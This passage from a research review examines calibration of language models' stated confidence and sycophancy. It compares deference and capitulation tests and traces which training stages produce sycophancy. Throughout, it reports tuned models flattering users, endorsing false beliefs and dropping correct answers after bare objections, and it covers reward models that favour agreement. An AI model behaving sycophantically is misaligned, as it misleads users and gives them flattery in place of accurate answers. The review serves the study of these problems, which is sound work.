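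Tuned models may still contain better information about their uncertainty than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in base models' internal activity that corresponds to stated confidence. In all three model families tested, adding this direction to the tuned versions' activity changed their stated confidence. Post-training had therefore not erased the base models' representation of confidence, though this does not show that the representation was accurate.

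### Post-training that rewards honest confidence

Developers can make calibration part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

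p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. That maximum is p², so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. With p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 100%. Ordinary RLVR would give an average of 0.6 in both cases.

If the penalty were log loss instead of the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 60% would earn about −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would score higher by giving the wrong answer.

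Damani and colleagues applied both kinds of reinforcement learning directly to the Qwen2.5-7B base model. They trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested on it and six other datasets.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
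| With calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Even ordinary RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA, because the model got more questions right. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose. The model did not become better at judging its answers. On HotpotQA, its ECE equaled its error rate, as it would if the model claimed complete certainty every time, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The base model's AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.54, while the calibration reward raised it to 0.69.

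The calibration reward reduced calibration error much more than the prompt did. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to first analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

Other methods can improve calibration too, including those that people often blame for harming it. *LoVeC* (2025) applied DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using preference pairs that favoured honest statements of confidence. This reduced the model's severe overconfidence, but an SFT version of the method left the model severely overconfident. SFT can still improve the calibration of token probabilities. In *Know When You're Wrong*, it cut the average ECE of an already tuned Qwen3 model from 0.163 to 0.034.

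Post-training therefore does not inherently harm calibration. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that training that rewards only correct or preferred answers does nothing to keep confidence accurate, and often makes it less so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly blame developers' habit of optimising accuracy without measuring calibration. Most of these repairs, however, started from models that were already tuned, so they show that further training can reduce overconfidence but do not show that it restores the base model's calibration.

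Training for honest confidence also has drawbacks. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) used SFT to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers had been right. The planned version failed because a filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. A revised version helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but the model stated only 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 7.5 points.

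*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that after training with calibration rewards, models' stated confidence still clustered on a few values, and right and wrong answers often shared the same value. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model sometimes states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use a wider range.

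## Sycophancy: what a changed answer measures

Tests of sycophancy measure two different behaviours. In a test of **deference**, the prompt contains a claim, such as "I think the answer is B", and the researcher measures how far the model's answer moves towards it. In a test of **capitulation**, the model answers first, the user objects, and the researcher counts how often the model drops its answer. Post-training can reduce one behaviour and increase the other, so two papers that use different tests can correctly report opposite effects on "sycophancy".

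### Two companies' base models

The earliest conflict concerned only deference. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used prompts in which a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks the model about the same issue. One user, Alice, is a language-processing researcher who disagrees that most work on text generation is on the wrong track. She asks whether the model agrees with that claim, and the model chooses "Agree" or "Disagree". Such questions have no correct answer. The score is how often the model sides with the user, and 50% means it leans neither way.

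Large models sided with the user much more than small ones. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and the tendency was already strong in models with no RLHF. Perez and colleagues found this worrying but perhaps unsurprising, because online discussions are often between people who share views.

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist then ran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's models, with very different results.

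| Model | Post-training | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| curie | None | 48% |
| davinci | None | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | None | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 93% |

This was a quick test on a few hundred questions. In August 2023 nostalgebraist repeated it more carefully and found 53.7% agreement for davinci and 53.5% for the newer base model davinci-002. Agreement did not rise with the size of the base model. An OpenAI researcher reported 56.7% for the GPT-4 base model. Two of the tuned models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, scored 35 points apart even though both were trained with FeedME, a form of SFT. The choice of training examples may therefore have mattered more than the method.

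Readers of the 2023 results suggested several reasons for the conflict. One of them, an Anthropic author, pointed out that the two tests might have used different statistics. Anthropic had counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged that answer's probability. This could have explained the conflict, because a model that gives the agreeing answer a probability of 55% on every question scores 55% on the average and 100% on the count. But when nostalgebraist recalculated the scores by counting, they hardly changed.

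Anthropic's prompts also ended with the start of the assistant's reply, "I believe the best answer is", which the replication had left out. Adding these words raised davinci's agreement from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's from 53.5% to 52.6%, so the omission did not explain the gap either.

Another reader doubted that Anthropic's model with "0 steps" of RLHF was a true base model. Anthropic's published recipe at the time began by training the model to behave as if it had just read fourteen sample conversations with a polite assistant. That training might well have taught the model to agree with users before RLHF began. But the same Anthropic author had already told nostalgebraist that the paper's models had skipped this step.

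None of the checks explained the conflict. The companies' pretraining data may have differed in a relevant way, but neither company has published it. ChatGPT transcripts cannot be the reason, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only weeks before Anthropic's paper appeared. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Google's PaLM with a result similar to Anthropic's. Base models of 62 billion parameters or more sided with users, and instruction tuning made them do so more. The safest conclusion is that pretraining can produce strong deference to opinions but does not always do so.

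Also, a base model may not be making a mistake when it agrees with Alice. Its task is to predict the next words, and text that expresses an opinion often continues with the same opinion. Whether 50% or 90% is the better prediction depends on the model's training text. Most later studies avoid this problem by using questions with a correct answer.

### Why a flip rate mixes two quantities

On questions with a correct answer, researchers usually report the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that change to the wrong answer suggested. Yao and colleagues split each flip into two quantities. Let a be the model's own answer and x the suggested one. The **lead** is how far the model prefers its own answer before it sees the suggestion, measured in log-odds:

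lead = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

A lead of 1 means that a is about 2.7 times as probable as x, and a lead of 3 means about 20 times. With the suggestion in the prompt, the probabilities change from p₀ to p₁. The **push** is the amount of lead that the suggestion removes:

push = lead − (log p₁(a) − log p₁(x))

The lead that remains is therefore lead − push. The model can switch to x only if x is now at least as probable as a, which means that the remaining lead is zero or less:

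flip ⇒ push ≥ lead

Any push greater than the lead also guarantees a flip when there are two options, but not when there are four, because the model may then move to an option that nobody suggested.

Suppose a base model and its tuned version both answer the same five questions correctly. Tuning has made the correct answer's lead over the wrong one four times as large on each question, and suggesting the wrong answer reduces that lead by 3 in both models.

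| Question | Base lead | Base flips? | Tuned lead | Tuned flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.0 | Yes | 4 | No |
| 3 | 1.5 | Yes | 6 | No |
| 4 | 2.5 | Yes | 10 | No |
| 5 | 4.0 | No | 16 | No |

The flip rate falls from 80% to 20%, although the suggestion moves both models by the same amount. Even if tuning had raised the push to 5, the tuned model would flip on only two questions, half as many as the base model. A researcher who looked only at flips would then conclude that tuning had made the model less responsive to suggestions, when it had made the model more responsive and much more confident in its answers.

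Sharpening alone would not lower the flip rate. If post-training multiplied all the logits by 4, with and without the suggestion, the lead and the push would both grow fourfold and the same answers would flip. The flip rate can fall only if the leads grow by a larger factor than the pushes.

Whether the two models in the table are pushed equally hard depends on the unit. The pushes are equal in log-odds, but relative to each model's own leads, the push on the tuned model is only a quarter as large as the push on the base model. Both units are valid, so anyone claiming that tuning left a model "just as easy to influence" has to specify which one they are using.

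### Deference in base models

Yao and colleagues measured lead and push in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, built on four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Two of the lineages, Meta's own and Tülu 3, share the Llama base. The test used four multiple-choice datasets, including 20 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. One line before each question named one of the options, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave each listed letter immediately after "Answer:". They tried 40 such lines, each in two wordings, varying who made the claim and how confidently.

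Post-training greatly increased the models' confidence in their answers. The top answer's typical lead over the second-ranked option grew by a factor of 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed. Llama 3.1, for example, rose from 64% to 67%, and Qwen2.5 stayed at 71%. These larger leads also make tuned models overconfident on multiple-choice tests.

When a user says "I think the answer is X", released models change their answers less often than their bases do. Yao and colleagues found that this was because the released models' original answers had larger leads over the alternatives, not because the suggestion moved the models less. Within any one checkpoint, the suggestion's effect varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead grew several-fold. Most changes therefore happened on questions where the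 model had been unsure.

Every base model moved towards the suggested option, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues chose ten pairs of these suggestions and checked whether each base model and its released descendant ranked the two in the same order, which they did in 196 of 200 cases. This is strong evidence that base models already weigh claims by their source, and that post-training mostly preserves the ranking.

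Much of what looks like deference in base models is a response to seeing an option's letter. The line "One of the listed options is B" does not indicate which answer is correct, but it produced between half and all of the push that a professor's statement did. A professor's claim or the user's own opinion added only about 1 to the push beyond this. Post-training raised that addition to between 2 and 4 in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama lineage. So even when measured by push, whether deference to a credible source increases with post-training depends on the recipe.

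The main analysis tested base models with a plain prompt and tuned models in their chat templates, so the templates could have produced these results. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every checkpoint in both formats. Using the tuned models' templates for their base models changed the typical lead by less than 0.5, except for Llama 3.1, where it fell by up to 1.3. No line's push changed by more than 1.3. The Llama, Tülu and OLMo tuned models had similar leads with and without the template, so their extra certainty was in the weights. For two tuned models, the template accounted for part of the effect.

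| Tuned model | Lead, plain prompt | Lead, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 to 10 | 11 to 12 |
| Mistral | 5 to 8 | 14 to 16 |

The ranking of sources depends more on the prompt format. With a plain prompt, the OLMo 2 base model shifted its answers more for the user than for a professor. Labelling the speakers "User:" and "Assistant:" reversed the order. The claim that a base model "trusts users more than experts" would therefore not hold in both formats, but the weaker claim that it takes account of named sources would.

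### When tuning makes small models easier to sway

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) independently made the same distinction, calling the lead a "truth margin" and the push "manipulation sensitivity". They tested 56 models from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the correct answer and one plausible wrong one, and they switched the order to cancel any preference for a letter. They kept only questions on which the model preferred the correct answer without pressure and had produced it at least once in 20 free-form attempts. The study measures deference, because all the pressure came before the model answered.

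Only prompts that endorsed the wrong answer had much effect. Averaged over the models, an expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, and the user's own opinion flipped between 17% and 47%, depending on how sure the user claimed to be. Five control prompts that suggested no answer, such as one that introduced the user as a professor, flipped fewer than 1%.

De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their tuned versions, using each model's flip rate under the most effective kind of pressure. The tuned model flipped less in 17 pairs and more in six. Five of those six had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, the typical increase in flip rate after tuning was 42 percentage points, and the typical decrease was 9. A researcher could easily conclude that post-training causes sycophancy after testing only small models, or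 that it reduces sycophancy after testing only large ones.

On questions that both members of a pair had answered correctly, tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. The drop is reliable across questions but not across models, because tuning raised the flip rate at some model sizes. The typical lead grew by 10.75 and the typical push by 2.67, so in log-odds the tuned models were easier to move. But their leads were also spread about four times as widely. When De Marez and colleagues divided each push by the spread of that model's leads, the difference in push between base and tuned models was no longer distinguishable from zero. The lead still grew substantially when scaled the same way.

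This also helps to explain the results for small models. In pairs of up to 2 billion parameters, tuning increased the lead only modestly and made the push larger, even relative to the model's own spread. In larger pairs, the lead grew faster and the relative push no longer rose. Yao and colleagues' main models, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, are just above the sizes at which most of the reversals occurred, so their finding that tuned models flip less should not be extended to very small models.

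Raising the average lead does not always reduce flips. When the user offered a bribe for the wrong answer, tuning raised the typical lead as much as it did under other kinds of pressure, but the flip rate fell by only 0.7 points. The tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had given up, but gave up 301 that the base models had kept. The flip rate depends on the questions where lead and push are nearly equal, and the typical question may be far from that point.

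A large lead makes a wrong answer harder to correct, just as it makes a right answer harder to overturn with a bad suggestion. De Marez and colleagues add that training a model to be less overconfident could make it flip more, by reducing its leads. Nobody appears to have tested this in their setting. This effect would not apply to the temperature repair, which divides lead and push by the same number.

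### The base models that almost never flipped

Gupta and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about base models. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including wrongly labelled examples, irrelevant arguments and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. Across all seven, the Llama 3.1 base model changed 11 correct answers to the one the cue suggested, while its tuned version changed 5,953. The Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 base models also changed only a tiny fraction as many answers as their tuned versions. The Qwen2.5 base model was the exception, changing 5,580 answers compared with 3,677 after tuning.

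Raw counts exaggerate the contrast because these base models gave far fewer correct answers that a cue could change. Flipped and retained answers totaled 3,173 in the Llama base model and 12,686 in the tuned model. Only one of the seven cues, a user's statement that some option is the answer, involves deference in the sense that Yao and colleagues tested. The following rates are calculated from the published counts for that cue, combined across its four datasets.

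| Family | Base: flipped / kept | Base flip rate | Tuned: flipped / kept | Tuned flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 / 410 | 0.5% | 896 / 1,752 | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12 / 648 | 2% | 425 / 2,573 | 14% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46 / 592 | 7% | 918 / 1,199 | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 19 / 206 | 8% | 811 / 1,406 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 457 / 1,344 | 25% | 378 / 2,480 | 13% |

In four families, tuning still raises the flip rate by a wide margin. The Qwen2.5 base model follows the user's suggestion more often than its tuned version does, perhaps because some of the base model's pretraining data was generated by tuned models. The gap is even larger for the fake earlier answer, which the base model repeats about 95% of the time.

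The table conflicts with Yao and colleagues, who tested four of the same five base models and found that they flipped more than their tuned versions. Yao and colleagues suggest that the studies are compatible because flip rates and pushes measure different things. The two measures do differ, but this conflict is about flips. A base model with small leads should flip easily if a suggestion pushes it at all, so the distinction between lead and push makes flip rates near zero harder to explain.

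The designs differ in several ways that could matter.

| Choice | Yao and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the base model | Plain text, with the chat template as a check | The same tokens as the tuned model |
| Where the answer is read | After "Answer:" | Directly after the prompt |
| Letters compared | Those of the listed options | A to P |
| Datasets | MMLU, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and one other | MMLU, HellaSwag, LogiQA and TruthfulQA |

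The studies agree about the tuned models they share. These models flip to the user's suggestion at rates of 12% to 52% in Yao and colleagues' study and 13% to 43% in Gupta and colleagues' data. The studies also agree about both Qwen2.5 models, since the base flips more in each study. The conflict is confined to the Llama, Mistral and OLMo bases, and the most likely cause is something about how the tests got answers from them.

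The small number of usable answers supports the same conclusion. In Gupta and colleagues' test of user suggestions on MMLU, the base model had 159 usable answers and the tuned model had 971. Yet Yao and colleagues found that, with a plain prompt ending in "Answer:", the Llama base model got almost as many MMLU questions right as the tuned model. The Llama base model could evidently give many correct answers that Gupta and colleagues' test did not elicit.

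Scoring the letters from A to P may have contributed. "A" and "I" are also English words, so a base model about to begin a sentence with "I" would appear to have chosen option I, which most of these questions do not have. A base model that favoured one letter would also look resistant. If it always chose A, it would be right about a quarter of the time on four-option questions and would never flip. The published counts cannot show how often either happened. For OLMo 2, though, Gupta and colleagues also report flips as a share of all the answers the base model had got right. This share, 5.3%, implies that nearly a third of those answers moved to a letter that was neither correct nor suggested, which would not normally happen if the model were engaging with the question and resisting the suggestion.

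The chat template alone is an unlikely explanation, because Yao and colleagues put the same base models into templates and found similar pushes. But they also started the reply with "Answer:". De Marez and colleagues ended their prompts in much the same way and also found many flips in base models. The main candidate explanations are therefore the missing answer prefix and the wider set of letters.

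Gupta and colleagues' measurements inside the models offer some support for this view. They tested whether a base model's internal activity could predict on which prompts its tuned version would change its answer. The AUROC was 0.70 with the user's suggestion in the prompt and 0.54 without it. The base models' internal activity thus reflected the suggestion, at least weakly, even when their answers did not change. For the five other cues in this comparison, including the cue made almost no difference to the AUROC, so Gupta and colleagues' claim about the origin of those biases does not depend on the dispute over user suggestions.

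The published results can narrow the disagreement but not settle it. To settle it, someone would have to run the three disputed base models on Gupta and colleagues' prompts with and without an answer prefix, compare the probabilities of only the listed answer letters, and report how much probability those letters received in total. Until then, the near-zero rates are weak evidence that base models resist suggestions, and the claim that post-training creates deference rests largely on those rates.

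### Giving up an answer after an objection

Capitulation gives a clearer contrast between base and tuned models. Yao and colleagues let each model answer a question and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This reply gives no reason and suggests no other answer, so they could not measure a push toward one. They instead counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer, and compared questions on which the models had started with similar leads.

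After an objection, the Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models dropped no more than 20% of their correct answers at any level of certainty, and almost none of the most certain ones. The Qwen2.5 base model dropped more than 20% only on the two-fifths of questions where it had been least certain. The released models dropped more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of the most certain fifth. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter after the objection, so its rate could not be measured.

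When the user's reply named a wrong alternative, as in "I think the answer is X", the tuned models adopted it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. For OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct, greater certainty in the initial answer barely reduced switching. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would give up its least certain answers first. Qwen2.5 Instruct came closer to that pattern, giving up nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones, fewer than its base did.

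The Llama base adopted the named alternative about half the time, regardless of how confident it had been in its first answer, so base models do not always keep their original answers. It may have been choosing between the two letters already in the conversation, with little regard to the question. The same tendency could make a base model appear to resist an objection that names no alternative, because its own answer is then the only letter available to repeat.

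The check of both prompt formats does not help here, because Yao and colleagues ran the conversations only in the chat template, which a base model may never have learned. They provide good evidence that these tuned models capitulate and that these three base models mostly don't, but weaker evidence that the base models keep their answers for the right reason.

Other base models have behaved differently. Yao and colleagues cite work in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time after a bare challenge, and the Olmo 3 base model gave up most of its correct answers on the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used. The differences may come from assistant-style data in the newer models' training, the test format, or both. The phrase "largely absent from base models" therefore describes a finding about three models tested in one format.

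Tuned models also vary a great deal. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that pushback without content changed 38.6% of the answers it counted from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 10.7% from Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.8% from the tuned Gemma 2 9B. Yao and colleagues did not test Gemma, and including it would have weakened the impression that post-training always makes models capitulate.

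The wording of the objection can also change which model looks worst. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven frontier models, each with a matched control that left out the user's objection. Some objections asserted the opposite answer and others only challenged the model's own, and the model rankings under the two kinds were almost unrelated. They also warn that a single flip rate combines cases where a model rechecks its work and corrects a mistake with cases where it abandons a correct answer. Yao and colleagues avoid this by counting only answers that were right to begin with. But on moral or political questions, nobody can mark the first answer as right, so a changed answer alone cannot show whether the model corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct answer.

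## Sycophancy: which training stage it comes from

Tests of the checkpoints between base and released models have found that much of the sycophancy is already there before preference tuning starts, and that preference tuning can raise or lower it. Before these tests, researchers had mostly blamed preference tuning, because people may reward answers that agree with them.

### What people reward

People seem to reward agreement, at least slightly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers used these labels to fit a regression predicting which answer people had preferred. It predicted 71.3% of held-out pairs correctly, roughly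 as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

Much of this preference for agreement may be agreement with users who are right, which is not sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. On average, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating than the rejected ones, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

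Sharma and colleagues also tested responses to 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher still, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement won 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive, though, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

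A reward model that sometimes favours agreement does not necessarily make the trained model more sycophantic. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and increasingly repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one the same reward model scored highest, the selected answers repeated such mistakes less often. They also note that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

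### When a reward amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when optimising a reward increases sycophancy. They start from the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight based on its reward r,

w(x,y) = exp(r(x,y)/β)

and then rescales. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The change from the starting model π₀ to the trained model π is then

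E_π[A] − E_π₀[A] = Cov_π₀(A, w) / E_π₀[w].

Sycophancy rises if and only if the right-hand side, averaged over prompts that contain a false belief, is positive. For a single prompt, if the starting model endorses the belief with probability p, the change equals

p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / E_π₀[w],

where w₁ is the average weight of the endorsements and w₀ that of the other answers. Endorsement therefore becomes more common exactly when w₁ is greater than w₀.

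The condition concerns average weights, which can rank behaviours differently from average rewards because the exponential gives disproportionate weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose a model corrects a false belief 70% of the time, earning a reward of 1 each time, and endorses the belief the other 30%. Nine in ten endorsements earn 0, but one in ten is unusually persuasive and earns 3, so the average reward for endorsing is only 0.3.

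| β | Average weight, endorsements | Average weight, corrections | Endorsement rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 26% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 71% |

The same reward makes this model less sycophantic under weak optimisation and much more sycophantic under strong optimisation.

When optimisation is weak enough, the average rewards determine whether training increases or reduces sycophancy. If people's choices follow the formula that the reward model assumes, the learned reward favours endorsements on average exactly when people's log-odds of choosing an endorsement over a correction are positive on average. A few overwhelming preferences for the correction can outweigh many slight ones for the endorsement, so the learned reward may favour corrections even if people choose the endorsement in most pairs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that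 the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they may share the misconception. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' test rated answers to other people's misconceptions, so they may have been less biased than ordinary users.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), preference tuning cannot change p if the starting model never endorses the false belief (p = 0). In this idealised setting, preference tuning amplifies a tendency the model already has from an earlier stage, so the theorem is compatible with the view that sycophancy begins before preference tuning.

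Shapira and colleagues generated 64 endorsements and 64 corrections for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A checkpoint tuned with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the corresponding SFT checkpoint.

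The most famous practical case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term preference signals in post-training. This is useful evidence because OpenAI knew what it had changed between versions, which outside researchers rarely do. It suggests that rewarding immediate approval can make a model more sycophantic, but because both versions were tuned, it does not show how sycophantic the model was before any preference tuning.

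### Three benchmarks at every stage

Yang and colleagues tested every released stage of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B on three benchmarks.

- **SycEval** uses 500 grade-school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions, and counts how often a user's false claim turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The claim always names a wrong answer, sometimes with invented evidence. Half of the claims come after the model's answer and half before the question, so the score mixes capitulation with deference.
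- **The opinion benchmark** uses the questions of Perez and colleagues, on which 50% is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** uses requests for advice and statements that contain an assumption. Its score here averages four rates: validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance, validating people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, and accepting the user's assumption.

The preference stage is DPO for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and a variant called APO for SmolLM3. All scores are percentages.

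| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
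| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Three of the four were in Olmo 3. In every case, the SFT checkpoint's score was already at least 92% of the preference-tuned checkpoint's. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions, came from the final RLVR stage. These results are strong evidence that preference tuning did not create most of the sycophancy in these three models.

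These results do not show that post-training as a whole makes models more sycophantic, because the benchmarks give conflicting results. Between the base and final versions, SycEval scores fell for all three models, while scores on the other two benchmarks rose. The results for SycEval's two subjects also conflict.

| Model | Mathematics: base → SFT → final | Medicine: base → SFT → final |
|---|---|---|
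| SmolLM3 | 65.6 → 37.0 → 25.2 | 66.1 → 86.0 → 80.2 |
| Olmo 3 | 76.8 → 46.9 → 60.6 | 84.1 → 86.7 → 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6 → 27.6 → 24.6 | 61.2 → 79.6 → 71.9 |

SFT made all three models much better at defending correct mathematics answers and worse at defending correct medical ones. Perhaps a model can redo a calculation when a user disputes it but has no such way to check a medical fact. The combined score also depends on how many answers in each subject the model got right at first. Mathematics made up about a third of the correct answers from Tülu 3's base and over half of those from its SFT checkpoint. The SFT checkpoint scored below the base's 59.0%, but with the base's mix of subjects it would have scored about 62%.

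ELEPHANT's average also obscures opposite changes. In Olmo 3, DPO made the model more likely to validate people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, raising the rate from 74.0% to 87.6%. On the same posts, the rate at which the model accepted the writer's framing fell from 87.7% to 70.5%, though the table's average excludes this rate. A small average effect can therefore mean that preference tuning changed the kind of sycophancy.

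### Base answers that make no sense

The base models' scores on ELEPHANT depend on how Yang and colleagues handled incoherent answers. Base models received a plain question-and-answer prompt, and many of their replies repeated themselves or drifted into new questions. Such replies rarely validate the user, so they count as not sycophantic. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mini remove replies that were incoherent or did not address the user's situation. Only 15 to 48% of the base models' replies remained, depending on the model and dataset, while most later checkpoints kept over 90%.

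The filter raised the base models' average scores by 10 to 16 points. SFT appears to add 27 to 35 points with the filter and 37 to 47 without it, so its effect is large but its exact size is uncertain. The base models' remaining replies may also come from easier or more typical requests, an advantage the later checkpoints did not have.

Filtering for coherence cannot fix every test. When Yang and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on whether a post's writer was at fault, Olmo 3's base model cleared 99.7% of the people whom Reddit readers had blamed, and SmolLM3's cleared 0.2%. Each model gave nearly every post the same label. Yang and colleagues recognised this and left the verdicts out of the average.

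### Sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction in each final model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model were also SFT datasets.

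This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematics word problems, including one about a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson, so the direction may partly track named characters and a cheerful tone. Adding the direction to Olmo 3's activity also barely changed how sycophantic the model's replies were. Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the stages, because preference tuning learns from the difference between two answers. In all three models, the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones.

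Even if a model becomes sycophantic during SFT, preference tuning may still be partly responsible. Much of the SFT data came from other companies' models, which had already been through preference tuning. SFT could therefore pass on behavior that preference tuning had created in other models, as may have happened with text-davinci-002. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this without the other companies' training recipes.

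### Yielding before post-training

Huang and Cai looked further back in training, testing 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. For each moral account, they supplied a first verdict for the model to defend, using both possible verdicts in turn. They counted as capitulation only the reversals beyond those that followed a neutral remark.

At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B had a 46% chance of reversing the planted verdict after the neutral remark alone. Without this control, those reversals would have looked like sycophancy. They also show that the checkpoint had only a weak tendency to keep the planted verdict, so "capitulation" at this stage means something closer to following the user's opinion.

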